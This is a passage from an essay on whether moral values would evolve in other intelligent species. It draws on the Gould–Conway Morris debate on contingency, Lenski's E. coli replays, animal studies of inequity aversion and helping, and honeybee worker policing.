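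Cooperation usually benefits humans, but the same essay objects to treating that benefit as a moral fact, since survival is not good by definition. Some philosophers think the benefits of cooperation bear on moral truth, but they need a further argument to show it. In the models, b and c count offspring or units of food, and someone else's loss matters only if it affects the success of the player or their relatives. A raid in which each raider uses up 1 unit and gains 3 has the same payoff as a successful exchange of favours, because the calculation leaves out the victims' losses.

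## Repeated evolution as a substitute for more cases

Biologists look for traits that evolved more than once to find out how often evolution actually produces a behaviour, which models cannot show. Many lineages have separately evolved eyes, brains and social groups, and their histories give some evidence about which features of human life other intelligent species would share.

### Replaying the tape of life

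In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould described the fossils of the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in the Canadian Rockies that preserves sea animals from about 508 million years ago. Many looked like nothing alive today. Gould thought only a few of the body plans of that time had left descendants, and that no biologist could have predicted which. The survivors included *Pikaia*, a small animal that may have been an ancestor of the vertebrates.

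Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life to that time, erase everything since and let it run again. If the survivors had been better adapted than the rest, they would survive every time, but if survival was more like a lottery, the survivors would differ with each replay. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten survivors from a hundred designs, so a lottery would almost never produce the same set twice. Gould thought survival was more like a lottery, and doubted that anything like a human would evolve again in a million replays.

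Biologists have since recognised many of the strangest Burgess animals as relatives of living groups. *Hallucigenia*, for example, was related to velvet worms. Powell and Mariscal argue that this does not refute Gould, because if early animals were less varied than he supposed, the surviving body plans had few alternatives to compete with, and their survival is no evidence that they were the best.

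*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould never formally defined contingency. John Beatty found two ideas in Gould's writing (*Replaying Life's Tape*, 2006). One is unpredictability, meaning that identical populations in identical environments can still evolve differently because mutations occur at random and in a different order. The other is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the starting point. A marble released inside a bowl lacks this dependence, because it rolls to the same place at the bottom wherever it starts, and we can't work out where it began from where it ends up. Gould thought that evolution does depend on its starting point. Whales, for example, lack legs just as fish do, but they still have the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

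If values are unpredictable, two populations of the same social ape, living apart in identical forests, might develop different moralities. If values depend causally on the starting point, intelligent apes might reliably come to value one thing and intelligent bees another. Darwin's hive-bees illustrate only this causal dependence, since he did not suggest that conscience would differ from hive to hive.

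### Conway Morris's reply

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had relied on, became Gould's best-known critic. In a 1985 paper quoted by Beatty, he had used an image similar to Gould's, writing that if the clock were turned back, the successful body plans might have included wiwaxiids, a group of extinct sea animals, instead of molluscs. He later decided that convergent evolution was evidence against such different outcomes. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many cases of unrelated lineages evolving similar adaptations, and concluded that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

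Conway Morris (2024) applies this to other planets in *Meeting the Aliens*, a lecture summary. He thinks we can make reasonable predictions about how aliens would move and sense their surroundings, and that they would evolve farming and intelligence. He admits that this makes it hard to explain why we have found no sign of them.

Gould did not deny that evolution repeats itself, and he accepted that physical laws constrain the general form of living things, but he thought the details that interest biologists could still vary widely. Powell and Mariscal therefore describe the dispute as one about relative significance, and Blount (2017), in *Replaying Evolution*, also says that biologists have been debating how large a role contingency plays. A list of convergent traits cannot refute Gould outright, nor can a trait that evolved only once refute Conway Morris.

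The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum takes a middle position in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects, always with wings, because physics allows few other ways to fly. But humans have four limbs only because a fish with four fins came ashore almost 400 million years ago, and could easily have had six. The same may be true of values. Some form of cooperation might recur in nearly every social lineage, while the belief that strangers deserve an equal share might be an accident of ancestry, like our four limbs.

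### Why repetition is evidence

If several lineages evolved a trait separately, we can treat each as a partial replay of evolution. Dolphins descend from land mammals and the extinct ichthyosaurs from land reptiles, yet both became streamlined swimmers with flippers. This natural experiment has some features of a designed one, since the lineages had different ancestors and similar surroundings.

Repeated evolution also avoids much of the selection effect that weakens the evidence from humans alone because, as Powell said on Carroll's podcast, observers need not come from a planet where intelligence evolved several times. We should therefore count only lineages other than our own.

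This may not completely remove the selection effect. Powell also said that arthropods (insects, crabs and their relatives) evolved brains before vertebrates did, and that arthropod hunting set off arms races among early animals. If vertebrates needed such rivals to become intelligent, most observers would find brains in several lineages on their own planet, even if planets like that were very rare.

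### What makes a good replay

The lineages must have evolved the trait separately. *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) gives the example of a rotating motor for swimming, which evolved once in bacteria and again in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

The lineages should also have evolved the trait through different developmental machinery, meaning the genes and processes that turn an egg into an adult. *Anolis* lizards do poorly on this test. Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, but each island has the same four types of specialist, including a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a long-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground. Losos and Beatty both took this repetition as evidence against Gould.

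Powell and Mariscal disagree, because the lizards all started with much the same body and way of developing. Many biologists call repeated evolution from such similar starting points parallelism, and reserve "convergence" for lineages that started further apart. Gould expected parallelism because he thought accidents had fixed the basic body plans, after which related animals would keep producing the same variations.

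Eyes are a better example. Vertebrates, molluscs and some jellyfish have eyes built like a camera, with a lens and a retina. A gene called *Pax-6* starts the development of eyes in both vertebrates and arthropods, and light-sensitive cells probably go back to a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal still think complex eyes evolved separately, because that ancestor probably lacked them and *Pax-6* does not determine the features that the eyes share. But they conclude only that complex eyes are likely to recur among animals that already have light-sensitive cells. Whether those cells would evolve again is an open question.

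The traits also need to have a similar function, and we have to say how similar the traits themselves are. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and pull them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Blount and colleagues think calling these traits convergent misses the point, because they do the same job in such different ways. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than twenty times, and vertebrates have a similar structure. This is stronger evidence than many animals being able to detect vibrations somehow. If two social species both kept the peace, one through guilt and the other through fear of attack, the function would have recurred without the value.

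Finally, we need to know how many lineages could have evolved the trait but did not. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never grew them. Suppose two lineages besides our own have some trait. If only three lineages besides ours, including those two, had the opportunity to evolve it, Laplace's rule gives a 60% chance that the next such lineage would do so. If thirty-nine had the opportunity, the chance is about 7%.

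Powell and Mariscal note that the vast majority of the about seventy lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They reply that an outcome can be improbable in each lineage and still be likely somewhere. If each of a thousand lineages had a 0.5% chance of evolving a trait, at least one would do so in more than 99% of replays of evolution. This is a good answer to Gould, whose claim was about what would appear in a replay at all. It is weaker support for a universal moral value, which would have to be present in nearly every intelligent species. Fairness could evolve in some lineage on every planet with life and still be missing from most intelligent species.

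### Replays in the laboratory

Biologists can also run small replays of evolution under controlled conditions. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and put them in identical flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Because the populations and their conditions started out the same, the experiment tests how unpredictable evolution is. Blount and colleagues report that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness. Beneficial mutations had often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA.

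The populations differed in one large way. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use citrate and grew to several times its former size. The other eleven never evolved this ability, although they would have benefited just as much.

The ability to use citrate could have been the result of one extremely rare mutation that might have occurred at any time, in any flask. Or some earlier change could have made the ability easier to evolve in that population. Zachary Blount and others tested these explanations by restarting the population from samples frozen at 16 points in its history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that a necessary mutation had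 occurred by then.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability to use citrate took so long to appear. The ability would have been slightly beneficial at the start, but cells that had it would have lost out to others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a time. After further mutations, it became slightly beneficial again, and competition had eased enough for cells that could use citrate to survive and improve.

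The citrate result is a problem for the biological benefit argument. The ability to use citrate would have helped the bacteria in every flask, but it evolved in only one. Fairness could likewise benefit every social species yet evolve in only a few, if it depended on earlier changes that happened for other reasons.

Other experiments test causal dependence by giving populations different histories and then the same environment. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and moved them to flasks with maltose, another sugar. At first some grew far better on it than others. After 1,000 generations their fitness was much more alike.

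Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of various designs, covering 17 species. Populations often evolved similar overall fitness, but the traits and genes behind it were less often similar. Selection was also less likely to produce the same result in populations that had been apart for longer or had adapted to environments that differed more. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026), which is about animal communication, likewise concludes that distantly related species are less likely to converge under similar conditions. The laboratory results are therefore least reliable for the case that interests us most, an intelligent species from another planet, because it would share no ancestor with us.

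More recent experiments do not clearly favor either repeatability or contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that populations evolved in very similar ways, but also that contingency was frequent, with many mutations helping only if certain others had come first. These findings are compatible, since populations can follow the same path even when each step depends on the last. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, found that history can also restrict how far a population diversifies.

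### Innovations that happened once

Biologists generally infer that an evolutionary innovation was improbable if it has no parallel, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Blount and colleagues list elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) among the many candidates. They also point to New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. If evolution reliably filled the same roles with the same kinds of animal, something like a deer or a cat should have appeared there. Instead, the islands had kiwis, moas, giant eagles and flightless parrots.

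In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science reported that most of the 23 were more than half a billion years old, but language was an exception. Vermeij thought the pattern came mostly from missing evidence. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) explains that the older an innovation is, the more likely gaps in the fossil record are to have hidden its other origins.

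Language is too recent for this explanation to work well. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that Vermeij also expects language to evolve again because it is a very good idea. But the ability to use citrate was also useful to the *E. coli* in Lenski's long-term experiment, and only one of the twelve populations evolved it.

A trait may also evolve rarely because the first species to have it outcompete any newcomers. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) argues that this happened with phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light. Phototrophy evolved twice early in the history of life, by very different chemical routes, and the organisms that had it filled the available niches so completely that later arrivals could not compete. It might therefore be easy to evolve even though it has only two known origins.

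Humans might block later intelligent species in the same way. The first species on a planet to develop language would then always be alone, however easily language evolved. But animals with complex brains lived for hundreds of millions of years before humans, when no species with language was there to block them, and as far as we know none of them developed language. This suggests that language does not evolve easily, even in clever animals.

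### Brains, colonies and culture

The table applies these tests to complex brains, eusociality (life in colonies where most members, usually sterile workers, help a few others to breed) and cumulative culture. It includes explicit moral codes for comparison.

| Trait | Known separate origins | What the lineages already shared | Lineages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex brains | At least three | Nerve cells | Most major animal groups |
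| Eusociality | Many in insects, and also in mammals | A great deal among bees, wasps and ants; much less between insects and mammals | Most insects and nearly all mammals |
| Cumulative culture on a human scale | One | No second lineage to compare | All other known species |
| Explicit moral codes | One | No second lineage to compare | All other known species |

Complex brains are the best example of repeated evolution. Powell argues that they evolved separately in arthropods, in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses and squid, each time along with good eyesight and an active body. Kershenbaum describes the common ancestor of humans and octopuses as "a little slime ball", and most of its descendants never became intelligent. Powell is especially impressed by bees, which can learn to choose whichever of two shapes matches one they have just seen, and then apply the same rule to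 smells. Powell thinks all three lineages evolved minds that represent a single scene with objects in particular places, and sort those objects into things to eat, avoid or chase.

But all three started with nerve cells, much as animals with complex eyes started with light-sensitive cells. The evidence therefore suggests that some lineages are likely to evolve complex brains on a planet where many animals already have nerve cells. It does not show that nerve cells, or animals, are likely to evolve.

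Eusociality has more origins, but not all are equally informative. Bees, wasps and ants have similar bodies and produce males in the same unusual way, so their many separate origins of colony life are rather like the case of the lizards on four islands. Termites, which are related to cockroaches, and naked mole-rats, which are rodents, are better evidence because they evolved from such different animals. Conway Morris expects alien life to include eusocial species too.

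If he is right, the social system we can most confidently expect elsewhere is eusociality, as in Darwin's example. No eusocial species is known to have language. Colony life may rarely lead to intelligence, or a suitable lineage may never have arisen. But the evidence from repeated evolution gives no reason to expect that intelligent species will usually live in anything like human families.

Cumulative culture looks much more contingent. Powell guesses that thirty or forty separate adaptations contributed to it, many of which evolved for unrelated reasons. She says our ancestors' hands became free because walking upright was more efficient than knuckle-walking, and millions of years passed before they made much use of their fingers for fine work. She sees this long accumulation of unconnected steps as typical of contingent outcomes. The citrate-eating bacteria have a similar history on a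 far smaller scale.

One objection is that people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of each other, which suggests that rapid cultural change was likely once the conditions were right. But they all had human brains and hands, so this is parallelism at most. It shows what humans tend to do, but it is little evidence of what dolphins or crows would do.

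Powell defends the whole view in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), arguing that minds like ours are probably common in the universe and that cumulative culture is very rare. A reviewer objected that she had ignored contrary evidence and other plausible interpretations of the history of life, and had shown at most how minds could have become common. The reviewer also accused her of treating humans as the standard for everything else.

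Powell would presumably reject that last charge, since she recommends studying convergence because it draws attention away from humans and towards animals like bees. But the reviewer has a point about how people choose which traits to count. They tend to start with abilities they admire in themselves and then look for other animals that have them. Picking a value because humans hold it raises the same problem. The charge of speculation seems stronger against her account of culture than her account of brains, because she has three lineages to compare for brains and only one for culture.

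### What recurrence can show about values

The repeated evolution of social groups gives some support to the first premise of the biological benefit argument, that the ancestors of any intelligent species will have lived in groups. Repeated evolution can also support claims about parts of morality. If animals with very different bodies and ancestors separately evolved food sharing, mostly where food was unreliable, we would have good reason to expect sharing in similar conditions elsewhere.

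The same method does not work for explicit moral codes, because they require language and the only lineage known to have it is our own, which we have to leave out. Finding more separate origins of cooperation among animals without language would not solve this problem.

Repeated evolution on Earth is also limited as evidence because all known organisms evolved on one planet and use DNA, nearly all with the same genetic code. As with human societies, studying more lineages can show what Earth's lineages have in common, but not how planets differ. Powell and Mariscal concede that without data from other planets, we cannot rule out an unknown shared cause behind even the best cases of convergence.

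Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that much of the cooperation on Earth depends on relatedness, and that nobody knows what aliens would have in place of genes. If individuals on another planet picked up new hereditary material from their neighbours throughout life, siblings might soon be no more alike than strangers. Favouring siblings would then have no obvious purpose there, however many times it had evolved on Earth.

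## Helping, fairness and rule enforcement in other animals

Researchers have tested many animals for helping, fairness and the punishment of offenders. None of these animals has language, so none is a second intelligent species, but studying them can show whether parts of human morality also evolved independently in other lineages. Our close relatives are the least useful for this, because any trait we share with them may come from a common ancestor. The ancestors of chimpanzees separated from ours less than ten million years ago, and those of capuchin monkeys about forty million years ago. If humans, chimpanzees and capuchins all resent unequal treatment, the feeling may have evolved only once.

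Birds and insects make better cases. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and the last common ancestor of insects and mammals more than 500 million years ago. It is very unlikely that either ancestor helped its neighbours or punished offenders. Parrots that help other parrots, and bees that destroy other bees' eggs, therefore probably evolved these behaviours separately from us.

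### Cucumbers and grapes

The best-known experiment on fairness in animals used capuchins. In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five females, each with a partner in the next compartment. An experimenter handed each monkey a small rock in turn and gave it food if it returned the rock. Capuchins will normally trade a rock for cucumber, but they much prefer grapes.

Each monkey had two sessions of 25 exchanges in each of four conditions, and she could earn only cucumber in all of them. The completion rates come from Emory University's *Yerkes Researchers First to Recognize Sense of Fairness in Nonhuman Primates*.

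| What happened in the next compartment | Exchanges the monkey completed |
|---|---|
| The partner traded a rock for cucumber | 95% |
| The partner traded a rock for a grape | 60% |
| The partner got a grape without trading | 20% |
| There was no partner, and the experimenter put a grape there | 55% |

Some monkeys kept the rock, while others returned it but then refused the cucumber, and occasionally threw the cucumber out of the chamber. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins dislike being worse off than a partner. Economists call a dislike of unequal outcomes inequity aversion.

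The last row of the table casts doubt on this conclusion. As Fletcher (2008) recounts, the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys refused cucumber just as often when no partner was there to get the grape. They may simply have been disappointed to receive cucumber when they could see something better. Refusals were also least frequent in the only condition where no grapes were visible.

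Brosnan and de Waal replied in 2004 that the average refusal rates did not show how refusals changed during a session. Refusals became more common when a partner was getting grapes, but less common when the grapes piled up in an empty compartment. This suggests that the partner mattered, though the evidence is a trend in five monkeys. The monkeys also refused most often when the partner did no work, which disappointment about food does not obviously explain.

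### Eighteen species

Many researchers repeated the experiment with other animals, and their results conflicted. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked for the original data from 30 publications and obtained them from 23. The data contained 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. In every study, an animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner received the same reward or a better deal.

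The study compared two explanations for refusals. If animals dislike inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner does better than they do. If they are only disappointed, they should refuse more often whenever someone shows them better food, whether or not a partner gets it. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means the condition made no difference to refusals.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% interval |
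|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last comparison is the most important because it separates the effect of the partner from the effect of the food. On average, the partner made no difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no clear effect of inequity when they looked only at species in which earlier studies had reported one, or only at chimpanzees or capuchins. In similar experiments, humans refuse more often when a partner gets a better reward, and disappointment can't explain the whole increase.

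This is good evidence against a strong, widespread dislike of inequity in tests of this kind, but it does not rule out weaker effects. For capuchins, the last comparison used only 30 animals, and its interval extends to an odds ratio of about 2.3. The analysis also left out dogs, because most dog studies count how many times the animal obeys a command before stopping. Those studies have often reported inequity aversion.

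*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of an aversion to unequal rewards in one of our closest relatives. The researchers tested six bonobos, keeping both foods in view throughout, and added data from an earlier experiment of the same design, bringing the total to nine animals. A bonobo's odds of completing an exchange were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better.

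Their second experiment tested whether apes refuse food because they are disappointed in the person handing it out. Chimpanzees had earlier refused the worse food more often when a human gave it to them than when a machine did, whether or not a partner was present. Bonobos, however, refused food from the machine most often when a partner was there to receive the better food, as inequity aversion predicts. With a human, the partner's presence did not increase refusals, even though a human had also handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues had no good explanation for this, and they tested only three bonobos with the machine.

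The results from birds are also mixed. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, tested a New Zealand parrot that lives in groups but does not seem to cooperate in the wild. The kea did not mind a partner getting better food or doing less work. In the data that Ritov and colleagues collected, grey parrots and three species of macaw did not seem to mind either. Cockatoos objected only when they had to work harder than their partners. However, a study of six crows and four ravens did report inequity aversion. If that last result holds up, it will be more informative than another positive result from monkeys, because crows could not have inherited the trait from a primate ancestor.

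### What a refusal would show

Even if some animals do refuse because a partner gets more, that would be only part of what people mean by fairness. A selfish animal can object to getting less than others, but someone who values fairness should sometimes object to getting more as well. According to Ritov and colleagues, in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to avoid getting less than another child. Radovanović and colleagues note that a dislike of getting more appears later in childhood, and not in every culture.

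The experiments also differ from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players equal, with nothing. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that an animal's refusal usually has no effect on its partner. The capuchin that throws away her cucumber ends up with nothing, while her partner keeps the grape. She may be protesting, but her refusal makes the outcome more unequal.

Animals may also deal with unfair partners by avoiding them. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which chimpanzees preferred to work with partners who shared more tolerantly. Capuchins refused to work with a partner who had previously taken more than its share, even when the rewards were equal and the partner could not cheat. Such choices could help sustain sharing without any concern for equality as such, since an animal only has to remember which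 partners were worth working with.

Capuchins seem to show reciprocity more reliably than inequity aversion. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) notes that experiments have consistently found capuchins returning favours when they share food, whereas their reactions to inequity vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or their housing. A species could therefore return favours without caring much whether everyone gets the same.

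### Helping and shared infant care

Helping can also be tested without any inequality. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues published results from one standardized test of 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. An individual could pull a handle to bring food within reach of its companions, but had to keep holding the handle and so could not get any food itself. Some species did this regularly and others hardly at all.

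By far the best predictor of how much a species helped was how much its members cared for others' infants. In marmosets and tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young. Humans also share childcare widely, and their helpfulness fitted the pattern. Chimpanzee mothers get much less help with their young.

This supports a conditional claim like those discussed earlier: if a species shares the care of its young, its members will tend to help each other without being asked. It is stronger evidence than a list of helpful primates, because it suggests a cause that could operate in other lineages. But the fifteen species cannot be counted as independent cases, because marmosets and tamarins probably inherited shared care from a common ancestor. The pattern therefore depends on a small number of separate origins.

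*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* compares eight species of the crow family, including some that breed cooperatively, with other group members helping the parents raise their young. The cooperative breeders were more helpful overall. Males, but not females, were also more helpful in species that nest in colonies. Corvids and primates evolved shared care separately, so finding a similar pattern in both makes it less likely that the primate result is only due to the primates' common ancestry.

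Shared care of young at most makes helping more likely, since there are exceptions in both directions. Meerkats are cooperative breeders, but they did not help in an experiment designed to test for it, and neither did cotton-top tamarins in one study. Rats and wolves have helped in some experiments, as have African grey parrots, which normally breed in pairs. Some of these differences may come from the tests, because an animal can fail if it doesn't understand the apparatus.

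We would also need to know how many intelligent species share the care of their young. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025), about 15–25% of bird species but only about 2.5–3% of mammal species breed cooperatively, partly because only mothers can produce milk. If intelligent species were a random sample of animals, most would not share care. If shared care helps intelligence to evolve, as some researchers believe it did in humans, it would be more common among intelligent species than among animals in general.

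### Parrots that pass tokens

In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported an experiment in which parrots helped each other get food. Two birds sat in neighbouring compartments with a hole between them. Both had learned to exchange metal rings with a person for pieces of nut. One bird had rings but could not reach the person, while its neighbour could reach the person but had no rings. The bird with the rings could gain nothing immediately by passing them through the hole.

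In their first trial, seven of the eight African grey parrots passed rings through a hole to a neighbour that could exchange them. They passed far fewer when there was no neighbour or the neighbour could not exchange the rings, so they were not just playing with the hole. They gave more to birds they were close to, and the birds returned the help when the roles were reversed. Six blue-headed macaws in the same situation passed hardly any rings.

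The grey parrots did not know in advance that the roles would be reversed, so they probably didn't give their first gifts in order to get something back. They may still have been following a habit that usually benefits them, since parrots in a flock meet the same companions repeatedly. Either way, their giving is evidence that a readiness to help evolved in birds separately from mammals. The macaws show that not all clever, social parrots share this readiness.

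African grey parrots are also among the species that showed no inequity aversion in the data Ritov and colleagues analysed. If both results are right, a species can be generous without objecting to unequal rewards. Expecting the two traits to occur together would be an example of Powell's bundling fallacy. Evidence that helping evolved several times should not make us much more confident that fairness also did.

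### How honeybees police each other

Insects provide the clearest examples of animals enforcing a rule. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. They rarely produce sons while the colony has a queen, because other workers eat their eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. When Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put male eggs laid by queens and by workers into the same hives in 1989, the bees removed nearly all the workers' eggs within a day but left many of the queens'.

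We can explain it by comparing how closely a worker is related to the males that the colony might raise. Suppose that the queen mates with n males, and each fathers an equal share of the workers. Two workers have the same father with probability 1/n. Workers with the same father are related by 3/4 and those with different fathers by 1/4, so their average relatedness is:

(1/n) × 3/4 + (1 − 1/n) × 1/4 = 1/4 + 1/(2n)

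A worker's son has no father and inherits a random half of his mother's genes. Another worker in the colony is therefore half as closely related to him as she is to his mother:

1/8 + 1/(4n)

A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is always 1/4, because the queen's mates contribute no genes to them. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4n), where n is the number of males the queen mated with. She is therefore more closely related to the queen's sons when n > 2.

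| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Whose sons a worker should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Other workers' |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | The queen's |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The queen's |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so a gene that causes workers to replace each other's sons with the queen's can spread. But a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 1/2, higher than any figure in the table. Each worker would therefore pass on the most genes by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs. Because they all destroy each other's eggs, hardly any of them gain by laying.

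The same principle gives different rules under different mating systems. In a species whose queens mate only once, workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone gives them no reason to interfere. If bees had moral views, one species might condemn a worker for having sons, while the other might help her raise them. Both would be favouring their closer relatives. An observer could call this a shared value, but could not predict from it how either species treats a worker's egg.

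### Testing the explanation across species

Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the prediction in 2006 with data from more than a hundred species of ants, bees and wasps. Policing was more common in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Workers also produced a larger share of the males where relatedness favoured it. Both patterns remained after the two biologists allowed for shared ancestry between the species. However, Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller had earlier analysed 50 species and did not find that relatedness affected who produced the males.

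In another study published that year, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine species of wasp with the honeybee. Fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing was more effective, and in species where workers were less closely related to each other. The second pattern makes sense if workers hold back because their eggs would be destroyed anyway. If they gave up reproduction out of devotion to close relatives, we would expect the opposite. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, many of its workers begin to lay.

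Powell doubts that relatedness explains most of this. She points out that workers also police each other in some colonies whose queen mated only once, and that termites do so too, although they inherit their genes in the same way as humans. This is good evidence that relatedness isn't the only cause, but it doesn't make relatedness irrelevant. When the queen has mated once, a worker is one and a half times as closely related to another worker's son as to a brother (0.375 against 0.25). Policing could still help her pass on her genes if, for each worker's son it raised, the colony raised two fewer of the queen's sons, perhaps because workers who lay eggs do less work. Powell prefers to explain policing by competition between colonies, since those that control internal conflict do better. Even if she is right, relatedness could affect which colonies police and how strictly.

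### Do insect colonies have norms?

Powell argued in 2023 that a bee eating an egg is enforcing a rule in the same sense as a human judge, though this is not obvious. Her reason is that a social norm is defined by what it does for the group, not by what the group's members think. In her account, a norm exists where many members of a group act against individuals whose behaviour would harm the group, whoever the victim is and regardless of the offender's rank or kinship to them. An animal that attacks only those who cheat it personally is therefore defending its own interests rather than enforcing a norm.

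Powell describes three kinds of policing in insect colonies. Workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, in some cases with 99% effectiveness. They control what larvae eat to keep too many from growing into queens, and kill surplus queens that do emerge. In some ant colonies without a queen, an ant that tries to rise above her place in the order of succession is marked with a chemical, and low-ranking workers then attack her. Offenders are sometimes injured or demoted instead of killed, so Powell thinks punishment might also teach individuals to behave differently.

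Powell's definition excludes many animals that seem more like us. Lions hunt and defend territory together, but they do not punish pride members who let others take the risks. Vampire bats share blood with companions who have fed them before, but a bat that fails to return the favour loses a partner at most. A cleaner fish will chase its mate for biting a client, but it does so because it loses the client. By Powell's standard, the best nonhuman examples of norms come from insects rather than apes.

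Westra and colleagues use a broader definition. They think the debate has stalled because researchers disagree about the psychology behind human norms, and so cannot agree on what to look for in animals. Research on animal culture had the same difficulty in the 1990s, when some psychologists insisted that culture required teaching and imitation. It made more progress after biologists looked for socially learned behaviour first and investigated the psychology afterwards.

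They therefore propose looking for "normative regularities", which are patterns of behaviour that persist in a community because of how its members react to those who conform and those who don't. The reaction could be an attack, avoidance, or a reward for conforming, and it need not come from a third party. They also distinguish two narrower kinds. The first is a set of these patterns that distinguishes one community from another of the same species. The second is a pattern that governs how members enforce other patterns, such as human norms about who may punish someone else's child.

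Some primates conform to their group in ways that might reflect social rules. Vervet monkeys that had learned to eat only pink or only blue maize tended to switch colours when they joined a group with the opposite preference. Female chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast gave up efficient tools after moving to communities that used worse ones. In a captive group, chimpanzees kept choosing tokens worth a carrot, as their highest-ranking female did, although most had discovered that another kind was worth a grape, which they preferred. But nobody has shown that other group members would have minded if these animals had behaved differently. Westra and colleagues suggest letting chimpanzees choose tokens both in private and in front of the group. If they chose the grape tokens only in private, social pressure would be a likely reason for the difference.

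Chimpanzees may also have a rule against killing infants. They looked longer at films of attacks on infants than at films of fights between adults. This could mean that they disapproved, or only that they were surprised. Unless chimpanzees also act against the attacker, looking longer is not evidence of a norm under either Powell's definition or Westra and colleagues' definition.

### Following a rule and merely fitting one

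Scientists can often describe an animal's behaviour with a rule that the animal does not follow, just as an equation can describe the motion of a falling stone, which cannot disobey it. In *Are Ants not only 'Social Insects', but also 'Nomic Insects'?*, Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024) apply this distinction to ants ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for norm). When fire ants build a raft from their own bodies during a flood, for example, researchers can predict the raft's growth by assuming that each ant obeys three rules: it stays still if others are on top of it, keeps moving if it is on top of others, and links up with its neighbours when it reaches a free space at the edge. The question is whether these rules guide the ants or only describe what they do.

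The philosopher Martin Kusch denies that ants follow rules. He argues that they would need concepts of correct and incorrect to do so, and that we have no idea how they could acquire these concepts. Humans are taught them by others and use them to justify their actions. De Waal set a much lower standard. He noted that ants repair damaged nests and spiders repair damaged webs, and suggested that a template of how the structure "ought to look" guides them.

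Lorini and colleagues leave three possibilities open. Ants may have no sensitivity to norms. They may follow rules that we could write as sentences, such as "if you find a small hole, enlarge it". Or they may have something simpler, a sense that what they find does not match how things should be. The third possibility needs care because an individual ant has no plan of the whole nest and can react only to what is nearby. A thermostat also corrects departures from a fixed state, and nobody thinks it has norms. To show that ants differ from thermostats in this respect, we would need evidence that they experience the mismatch as wrong, and it is hard to see what behaviour would provide it.

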